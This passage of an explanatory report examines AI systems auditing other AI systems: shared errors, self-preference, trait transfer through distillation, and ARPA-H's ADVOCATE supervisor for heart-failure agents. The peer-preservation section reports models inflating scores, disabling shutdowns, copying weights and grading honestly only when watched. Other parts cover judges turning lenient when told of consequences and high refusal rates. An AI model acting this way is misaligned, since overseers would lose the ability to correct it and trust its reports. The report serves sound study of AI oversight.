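Two of the five families had only one model each, which weakens the comparison between families because those models appeared only in mixed pairs and both were less accurate than average. Without them, mixed pairs still did at most one point better than pairs from the same family. False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A bank would therefore learn more by testing the two models it plans to use than by requiring them to come from different companies.

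Even with a reasonably accurate second model, disagreement exposed only 39% or 43% of the better model's errors, depending on the probe. The models were also judging fixed claims, whereas in most audits one model checks text that another has written. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more in that case.

Requiring an auditor from a different developer can make an AI system less secure. In a September 2026 security test, Wang (*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*) compared AI agents that audited their own plans with agents whose plans were audited by another developer's model. Attacks succeeded in 10.3% of runs with the outside auditor and 4.5% of runs with self-audit.

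The average combines opposite results for different models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 33.3% of runs with an outside auditor and in none with self-audit. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in none with an outside auditor and in 14.8% with self-audit. No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 either way. Wang concludes that different developers' safety training produces shared blind spots. The simpler explanation that GPT-5.5 was the better auditor fits the figures at least as well. No attack succeeded when GPT-5.5 audited itself, and apparently none did when it audited the two Claude models. The test was small, with 338 runs spread over four methods of defence.

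### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A regulated firm may have few cases with known answers on which to measure false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to detect some false agreement without known answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, both have accepted the false one, even if nobody knows which it is. The researchers call the share of pairs on which this happens the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

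In one pair of claims used by Gorbett and colleagues, the first is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that 61 is larger. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, false agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 of those 10, both models reject the true claim. Their answers are consistent, as correct answers would be, so no check for contradictions can find these errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no unlabelled test of this kind can establish a higher minimum for false agreement without further assumptions.

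The method works worst on models that have learned to answer opposite questions consistently, which are the ones a firm would most like to use. These models rarely contradict themselves, so their floor is close to zero however often they are wrong. In written answers, the models tested contradicted themselves fairly often, partly because they were inclined to say yes. After the researchers corrected for that, the floor captured 30% to 78% of false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset. With probes trained on both claims in each pair, it captured as little as 5%.

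A bank could apply the method to a loan summary by asking both models whether the applicant's regular income is above 5,000 a month, and separately whether it is 5,000 or less. The method would not reveal the error if both models had misread the bonus from the earlier loan file. Someone also has to write the opposing claims carefully, because if both claims in a pair were true, two correct models would look wrong.

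The floor gives a minimum rate of shared errors, but most of the errors it misses are among the claims that both models accept. A reviewer with access to the models' internal activity can search those claims more efficiently. In one test, Gorbett and colleagues ranked the accepted claims by how uncertain the less confident probe was. About 23% of the most uncertain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. A detector they trained to find shared errors worked well on its original dataset but poorly on others, so a regulator could not simply give every firm the same detector.

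### When the panel is unanimous

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested a panel on a task close to an audit. Three small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, decided whether to accept short factual claims. Zhou and Lin had falsified 300 of the claims by changing a number and another 300 by changing a name. The correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names, about the same as in Kohli's panel.

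Zhou and Lin then looked only at the falsified claims that a stronger model had correctly rejected, to exclude claims that were too hard. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the false numbers, about 3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They accepted only 3.1% of the false names, but this was 18 times the expected rate. A regulator therefore needs both the rate and the multiple, because the multiple can be large even when the risk is small.

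Many firms would check only the cases on which the judges disagree and let the panel decide the rest. Under that procedure, 20% of the false numerical claims still passed because the judges had unanimously accepted them. Zhou and Lin instead propose testing a panel on labelled claims first. If the judges' misses are strongly correlated, the firm should check every claim that the majority accepts, including those accepted unanimously.

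When the same three judges received a trusted reference text for each claim, they no longer unanimously accepted any claim with a falsified number or name. This was an easy test, since the reference directly contradicted the change. Of 190 false scientific claims, the judges unanimously accepted 10 without references and none with the relevant abstract. Without references, a panel of larger models from the same three developers unanimously accepted 21 of the 190, although its majority vote accepted about as many as the smaller panel's did.

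When a crude search tool chose the reference text, the panel still rejected nearly all the false scientific claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from 60% to about 30%. References also made the panel worse at rejecting claims that contradicted themselves. It accepted about 1% of these without references and 14% with them. An auditing system should therefore check a document for internal contradictions separately from comparing it with the source.

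### Where mixed teams do better

Some of the best evidence for mixing developers comes from medicine. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three AI "doctors" discussed a case until an AI supervisor settled on a ranked list of diagnoses. The mixed team was OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of the other teams used three copies of one model.

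On rare diseases, the mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best single-developer team. The right diagnosis was in the mixed team's top ten in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the single-developer team. On 165 complex case reports, the mixed team led 36.4% to 35.8%, a difference of one case. Teams of identical models sometimes did worse than one copy working alone, which the researchers attribute to copies reinforcing each other's mistakes.

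The comparison does not entirely isolate the effect of mixing developers, because o4-mini supervised every team, so the Gemini and Claude teams also had a supervisor from another developer. Discussion also sometimes led the mixed team to lose a correct diagnosis. On most of the datasets, the mixed team was wrong and a simpler system was right in 7% to 14% of cases. The top-ten result is more relevant to an audit, since much of an auditing system's purpose is to show a doctor the right alternative.

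*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, also found a benefit from using a panel. Its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped much more than giving an existing model a new prompt. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be useful, although a few different models could have done almost as well.

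Two other medical studies found little or no gain from voting. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0% on medical questions, while the best single model scored 88.3% at a tenth of the cost. The best committee of four, chosen with hindsight, scored only 89.4% and cost three times as much as the single model.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four teams of three models on 200 radiology questions. On average, the teams did slightly worse than their best member. One team combined models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. When these models had no supporting evidence, their majority vote was wrong on 14.5% of the questions, and in about half of these cases all three had chosen the same wrong option. Evidence helped much more than voting. When 34 models each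 received a short explanation written by a clinician, their average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinicians knew the right answers, so this is the most evidence could achieve. Material from an ordinary search raised accuracy only to 76.0%.

Differences in accuracy among the models in a team may explain much of the conflict between these studies. Chen tried all 455 trios from a group of 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the best member on a harder test and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, a mixed team beat repeated answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. Yuan and colleagues also picked three models that had performed about equally well in their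 preliminary tests.

A majority vote also discards some of a mixed panel's correct answers. On Chen's mathematics problems, the best model was right 83.6% of the time, but at least one of the 67 models was right on 94.8% of the problems. It is hard to identify which model is right, and on another set of tests, four automatic methods of picking the right model for each question gained almost nothing. In an audit, a person can open the file when one model disagrees, so the disagreement can be useful even if that model would have been outvoted. However, this produces more false flags, as with any panel in which a single objection is enough.

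People can add knowledge that the models lack. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared the diagnoses of physicians and language models on the same written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the models outperformed the average physician, but the physicians were still useful because they made different mistakes.

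## Auditors that share a developer or training data with the audited system

Systems with nothing in common can still fail on the same hard cases, as the independently written programs of 1986 did. An auditing system that shares a base model, training data or a safety filter with the system it audits also risks common-cause failures. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this risk with two probabilities. With probability γ, the shared part makes both systems miss a fault. Otherwise each system misses it with probability q, independently of the other. This gives:

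P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q²

If γ and q are both 5%, each system misses 9.75% of faults, and 5.2% of faults escape both. Adding a third system with the same shared part lowers the proportion that escapes all of them only to 5.01%, and adding more such systems cannot bring it below 5%. If two systems had the same miss rates but independent errors, less than 1% of faults would escape both. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume values for γ instead of measuring them, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the problem in practice.

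### Whether models favour their own text

If a bank uses one model to write explanations of its loan decisions and a copy of that model to grade them, the grader may prefer explanations written the way it would have written them. Panickssery and colleagues reported this tendency, called *self-preference*, in 2024 after experiments with news summaries. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) recounts that leading models recognised and favoured their own text, and that those that recognised it better favoured it more. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) strengthened both tendencies.

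A model may also favour its own text because the text is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that counting how often a judge picks its own answer cannot separate this explanation from bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with the verdicts of uninvolved models and counting only the difference as bias.

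A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may simply be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on that question, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competing one, and measured the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They counted only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second as self-preference.

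| Judge | Test | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65% | 42% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62% | 43% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 36% | 35% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. About 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In the repeat of the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker ones. That repeat used only 59 to 173 summaries per test, and GPT-5 decided which ones were weaker, so its result is not conclusive. Some models, especially larger ones, still showed a clear bias. On the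 general-knowledge test, 7 of 11 did, including all five Qwen2.5 models.

When a model audits its own work, every fault it needs to find is in a case it has already got wrong. On cases that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it had a 43% chance of voting for another model's wrong answer, so it would audit itself badly even if it didn't favour its own answers. A different model would have got some of those cases right. Kim and colleagues found that their judge models overrated weaker models, most of all those from the judge's own developer or family.

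A model can grade its own work more strictly than people do. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote and graded statistical reports for claims of racial bias in Californian sentencing. Its overall grade was 0.05 lower than that of human graders. For how well the reports described the limits of their data, it gave 0.75, while human graders gave 0.94. But GPT-5-mini graded only its own reports, so it might have graded another model's even more strictly.

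### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often build smaller or cheaper models by *distillation*, which means training one model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. An auditing system may therefore have learned from the system it audits, or both may have learned from the same teacher. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

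In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended the experiment. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, actor or politician, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. They trained another copy on numbers from a model that had not received the instruction, then asked both copies to name their favourites.

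A copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison copy. Preferences for animals passed on less strongly, and Qwen became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored them. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a model from the French company Mistral. A simple classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, at distinguishing the numbers of a teacher with a preference from ordinary ones, so a developer who screened the data this way would have found nothing wrong.

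*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model through the numbers it generates. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student built from the same model learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in much the same direction, and this makes it favour cats too. Removing the shift from the teacher stopped almost all of the preference from passing on, and reversing it in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

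If this explanation is right, the numbers should have little effect on a different model, because each model represents cats in its own way. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models that started training from different random values. Blank and colleagues likewise found that a shift taken from one model reliably helped predict that model's own numbers, but not another model's.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained thousands of student models, each with a teacher that differed from it in one or more ways. They used small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, and mostly tested preferences for animals. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and by how much their preference typically rose.

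| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting values and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

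Using a different base model therefore greatly weakens the effect but doesn't rule it out. Some results were also far above the averages. The largest rise between two Pythia models with different starting values and data order was 61 points. Tang and colleagues warn that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial practice.

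A different base helped less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. A liking for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the student picked up more from the different model than from a teacher built on its own base. A developer that owns both models can easily use this method. Someone who copies a competitor's model through its public service usually sees only the text, so the weaker results in the table are a better guide to that case. But ordinary prose can carry more than numbers can, and Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

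The transferred traits can be harmful. Hughes (2026), in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models picked up violent tendencies from training data that never mentioned violence. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training often strengthened a trait in the student that was related to the teacher's but not the same, which a developer who tested only for the teacher's trait could miss.

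None of these experiments had a student model audit its teacher. If a lending model learned to favour one kind of borrower and passed this bias on to the model that audits it, the auditor might well fail to flag the resulting decisions. This inference from the results is plausible but untested.

### When a bad report would shut the other system down

An auditing system may also notice a fault and not report it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two Californian universities on what they call *peer-preservation*. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese open-weight models. Each model worked for a fictional company and had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the server that held the other agent's weights,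 the numbers that make up a trained model. If the model did the job properly, the other agent would be shut down, and nobody had told the model to prevent that.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, describes the tasks, some of which closely resemble audits. In one, the model summarised a year of another agent's financial data and graded the agent from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which triggered a shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, and an honest score would fall below the pass mark. The model could also edit the file that controlled the shutdown. The researchers varied the two agents' history of working together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The model found this history in a company file, in its instructions or in a stored memory.

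All seven models sometimes protected the other agent, even when the two had worked together badly, and they did so more when they had worked together well. They inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. In some cases, a model graded accurately when it believed people were monitoring it and inflated the scores when it believed they were not. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused such tasks and called the shutdown unethical. An agency would notice a refusal but could mistake inflated scores for a clean audit.

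The replication tested five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash, so the 99.7% figure may no longer describe that model.

Loyalty to related models seems unlikely to explain why AI auditors protect the systems they grade. In the replication, four models graded either an AI agent that might be shut down or a human employee who might be fired, with the same history of collaboration, and protected both to a similar extent. If it makes little difference whether the colleague is an AI system, it probably makes little difference who developed it, although a direct comparison of related and unrelated models would be better evidence. Regulators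 should therefore not expect an auditor from another developer to be free of the problem.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen often in a real audit. The company was invented, its files pointed plainly to a shutdown, and the models may have been playing a role. Song told Kahn that the team does not know why the models behave this way. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind's work on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown. The scheming almost vanished when the prompts did not stress the importance of achieving the goal, and companies' real prompts almost never do. Song replied that the peer-preservation prompts contained no such language either. The team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when it ran in software that companies really use, though the situation was still staged.

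In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of leniency in judges that had no shared history with the system they judged and nothing to sabotage. Three models judged whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. In some runs, the judge read one added passage stating that models with low scores would be retrained or permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. The largest change was in a DeepSeek model's judgements of subtly harmful responses. The model called 33.1% of them unsafe without the added passage and 23.3% after reading that high scores would lead to release.

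The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues' summary gives average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two sets of safety questions, but the paper's detailed results average only 0.3 to 2.6. On one of the two sets, Alibaba's judge became slightly stricter on some kinds of response. The judges also became more lenient when the added passage promised a reward, so an attempt to save someone probably doesn't explain the shift. A mention of high stakes may just have made them less likely to object.

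Reading an auditor's written reasoning would detect some of this leniency. In 99% of the replication's transcripts in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognised the conflict with its instructions and justified its choice. But in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, a keyword search of the DeepSeek judge's reasoning across 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences.

A simpler precaution is to withhold from the auditing system any record of past work with the audited system and any information about what will happen to that system if it fails the audit. The auditor should also be unable to edit the audited system's files or controls, since sabotage had the highest rates in the peer-preservation experiments.

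An auditor may be too lenient even when it has no information about the consequences. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judged whether other AI systems had completed tasks on a computer. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as finished, which accounted for two thirds of all errors. Stricter judges, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, caught more failures but also rejected more successes. A firm can measure a judge's leniency with a set of deliberately unfinished tasks, whichever company made the judge.

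### Two suppliers with one ancestor

Gupta and colleagues present their three judges as a diverse group, but one was related to both of the others. DeepSeek made that judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on output from its own R1. The other two judges were a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. The supplier disclosed the connection in the model's name, but a bank that buys models from two companies may have no such sign that they are related.

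In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

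A model trained on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, can learn the wrong answers along with the right ones, even if they carry no hidden signal. For an audit, what the model copied matters more than whether the copying was fair. Suppose a hospital uses an American model to give treatment advice and a Chinese one to check it. If the Chinese developer trained its model on the American model's medical answers, the two may repeat the same mistake about a drug, even though the companies compete. Distillation could explain part of the error correlation between model families, but so could hard questions and the web text that most developers use.

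Ghanem and Al-Bander count a distilled version of a model as part of the same family. Their scheme relies on suppliers to describe a model's origins truthfully, and a company that has broken a competitor's terms of use has an obvious reason not to. A supplier that bought training data from someone else may not know the model's origins. Counting joint misses does not depend on the supplier's word, and it detects shared errors whatever their cause, but only on the kinds of cases tested.

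### Rival developers that test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models to get an outside check. Each published its results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations, for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with seriously harmful plans, such as making drugs or biological weapons.

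OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, attempts to bypass safety rules, factual accuracy and scheming. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the accuracy tests, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused far less often but made more false statements. A bank choosing between the two developers' models would need both the refusal rate and the rate of false statements, because a model can avoid false statements by refusing to answer most questions.

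Both companies acknowledged that these were not exact comparisons. Each knew its own models better than the other's, and each had relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests. The results therefore apply more to the models than to the products customers use, which may have extra filters and instructions. Each company also chose its own tests, so they would have missed a weakness that neither thought to look for.

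Rivals, unlike an auditor hoping for repeat business, have a commercial reason to look hard for each other's faults. But they may also hold back, since each can expect the other to publish in return. In the exchange, Anthropic reported that every model it studied except o3, including its own, sometimes flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs. It could find this in both companies' models because its researchers had decided in advance that such behaviour was a fault.

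## Hospitals: an AI supervisor for AI that treats heart failure

The US government is paying companies to build AI systems that would treat people with heart failure, and paying Stanford University to build another AI system that would supervise those systems. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the US health department, is funding the work through a programme called ADVOCATE. ARPA-H named the teams in September 2026. It committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year programme, which costs $62.7 million in total.

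Treating heart failure takes many small decisions. Clinicians introduce four classes of drugs and raise the doses over several months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values at each step. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four classes. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

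| Role | Team | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical agent | Atman Health | A language model talks to the patient, and a separate rules engine makes the clinical decisions |
| Clinical agent | Tempus AI | Adds continuous monitoring to the company's patient app, with deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
| Clinical agent | UpDoc | A language model talks to the patient, and rules written by clinicians check each proposed action before it takes effect |
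| Supervisor | Stanford University | A three-stage system monitors the clinical agents |
| Hospital trials | Duke University | Tests the agents in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Hospital trials | Kaiser Permanente | Deploys the agents across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |
| Outside evaluator | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Assesses technical performance and clinical outcomes |

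UpDoc's award is worth up to $9.2 million, according to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). The three clinical teams have 24 months from the award of their contracts to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

ARPA-H's January call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), sets out the schedule. The outside evaluator tests the systems on synthetic patients from month 9 and with human users from month 21, and ARPA-H may drop teams after each round. The remaining systems then enter 15 months of hospital trials that randomly assign patients to an agent or to usual care. ARPA-H has funded only one supervisor, so it has no substitute if Stanford's performs badly.

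### What the agents may do without a clinician

Clinicians prescribe the agents to patients. ARPA-H wants the agents to answer questions, suggest diagnoses, change appointments and manage prescriptions without a clinician's approval. They could change existing prescriptions for heart failure, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). Hospitals decide which actions the agents may take, and have to set limits and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations.

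The supervisor would read what the patient tells the agent and what the agent proposes. It would assess how risky, urgent, accurate and uncertain each proposal is, then let it proceed or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode.

For most actions, the supervisor would replace a human check. ARPA-H wants to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve a model's output before it affects a patient. In its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, ARPA-H advises that "more automation is preferred" for both kinds of agent. A later amendment made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in choosing the winners, according to *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade.

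Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the clinical agents. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told reporters that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety".

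### One dose change in three stages

ARPA-H describes Stanford's design in one sentence. The supervisor uses outlier filtering, then rule-based screening, then a "deep-research auditing agent", with more computation at each stage. It gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. Readers have to infer from this description what each stage could catch.

In an invented example, a woman with heart failure takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day. The drug helps her heart but makes her body retain potassium, and too much potassium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The clinical agent proposes raising the dose to 50 mg. Her last blood test, five weeks ago, showed a potassium level of 4.7, and the hospital's rules forbid raising the dose if the level is above 5.0. Two days ago, she told the agent that she had switched to a salt substitute. Many salt substitutes are mostly potassium chloride.

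*Outlier filtering* would compare the proposal with the usual treatment for such patients. It could catch a misplaced decimal point that turned 50 mg into 500 mg, or an agent that suddenly began raising everyone's dose. But 50 mg is a common dose, so the proposal would pass. The filter would also tend to flag sound treatment for unusual patients.

*Rule-based screening* would test the proposal against explicit conditions, such as limits on potassium and forbidden drug combinations. If the blood test had shown 5.4, this stage would have stopped the increase. At 4.7 the proposal passes, because the salt substitute appears only in a conversation, not in the list of medicines. A rule requiring a blood test from the past four weeks would also have stopped the increase, but only if someone had thought to write it.

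This stage may also repeat checks that the clinical agents already make. Atman's engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, and UpDoc's rules check every action. If Stanford bases its rules on the same medical guidelines, its rules will catch programming errors in the agents' rules but share any gaps in the guidelines. Both sets of rules could also produce wrong results if they relied on the same misreading of a patient's record.

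The *auditing agent* could look for evidence that no rule covers. It might split the proposal into two claims: that the woman's potassium was safe at the last test, and that nothing relevant has changed since. It could then read the conversation, look up the salt substitute, find that the second claim is false, and refer the case to a clinician, who would order a new blood test. If the woman had never mentioned the salt substitute, no stage could have detected it.

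The result also depends on which cases reach the auditing agent. If it reviews only the cases that the cheaper stages flagged, it can dismiss false flags, but it never receives the spironolactone proposal, which those stages passed. It could catch that error by reviewing everything they pass, but this would cost much more. ARPA-H's announcement does not specify which cases the agent would review.

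Response time is another constraint. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond within three seconds after year one and within one second after year two. A search through records and medical literature may well take longer, which is acceptable for a dose change but not for a reply to a patient with chest pain.

### A monitor for brain scans that has published results

Stanford researchers have already tested a simpler kind of supervisor on a commercial, FDA-cleared product that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The maker doesn't disclose the product's design or training data, so a hospital can judge it only by its inputs and outputs.

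Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five neural networks with different designs to detect intracranial hemorrhage, using 18,370 scans from a public collection. Each network independently classifies a scan as showing a hemorrhage or not. The system, which the researchers call an *ensembled monitoring model*, reports how many of the five results match the product's. The table shows the results for 2,919 scans from the researchers' hospital.

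| | All five networks agreed with the product | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Product was right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Product was wrong | 138 | 454 |

At least one network disagreed with the product on 77% of its errors and 36% of its correct answers. A radiologist who rechecked every disputed scan would recheck 45% of all scans and find an error in about one recheck out of three.

Most of the errors were missed bleeds. The published counts imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds and that all five networks also missed 117 of those 532. When the product and all five networks reported no bleed, they were wrong about one time in eight. That rate is high partly because 45% of the test scans showed bleeding. If only 5% did, the rate would be just under 1%.

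Most of the unanimous errors involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like blood, so some cases were hard for every system, as in the 1986 software experiment. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous wrong answers could give clinicians false confidence. The systems may also share training data, but the researchers do not know whether the product's maker used the same public scans.

To limit false alarms, the researchers recommend rechecking a "bleed" result only when at least three of the five networks disagree with it, and a "no bleed" result only when all five do. Their figures imply that these thresholds flag about a third of the product's false reports of bleeding but only about a fifth of the bleeds it misses. A hospital that followed the recommendation would therefore catch a much smaller share of errors than the 77% in the test.

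How useful the flags are depends on how common bleeding is. If 30% of scans show bleeding, the flags on "no bleed" verdicts find about two missed bleeds for each false alarm. At 15%, they find about one missed bleed for each false alarm, and at 5% they raise more than three false alarms for each missed bleed they find. The researchers concluded that checking "no bleed" verdicts was worthwhile only at 30%. For "bleed" verdicts, the gain in accuracy outweighed the false alarms at all three rates.

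ADVOCATE's supervisor has a harder task. Each of the five networks was trained on thousands of labelled scans to answer one yes-or-no question, whereas ARPA-H wants a supervisor that can evaluate conversations and treatment for any disease. An error that both AIs miss is also more dangerous in ADVOCATE. A radiologist still looks at the scan when the monitor agrees with the product, but a dose change that the supervisor approves can take effect without a clinician seeing it.

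### Whether the supervisor may share a base model with the agents

ARPA-H requires independence but defines it loosely. Its call for proposals says that developing and training the supervisor independently is essential, partly to minimise "AI sycophancy". A company that wanted to build both a clinical agent and a supervisor had to submit separate, "technically independent" proposals. Technical independence means that an agent can work with a different partner without modification. Two agents built on the same base model could meet this definition, because it only tests compatibility.

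The rules also exclude projects that build a foundation model from scratch, so the teams must start from existing ones. Neither the January call nor the FAQs require the supervisor's base model to differ from those of the clinical agents.

There was a real possibility that the clinical and supervisory agents would share a base model. In ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Teaming Profiles*, a list of organisations looking for partners, Anthropic offered its models for both, though this was not an award. UpDoc (2026) announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA had joined its project, and Innolitics, a consultancy, reports that UpDoc's earlier product used models from OpenAI and Google. ARPA-H did not name a base model for Stanford's supervisor in its announcement.

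If that supervisor used an OpenAI model, it might share more errors with UpDoc's agent than with the others. In the spironolactone case, a clinical agent might overlook the salt substitute because its base model does not connect salt substitutes with potassium, and an auditing agent built on the same model could easily do the same. Using another developer's model would probably help only somewhat, since mixed-developer teams were only slightly better at diagnosis.

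The clinical and supervisory teams will also train their systems on records from the same hospitals and adjust them using feedback from clinicians there. If those clinicians habitually underdose older women, both systems may learn that such doses are normal, and the supervisor's outlier filter might then flag the correct dose. The FAQs say that the supervisor would benefit from a wider range of data than heart patients can provide, which would reduce the overlap a little.

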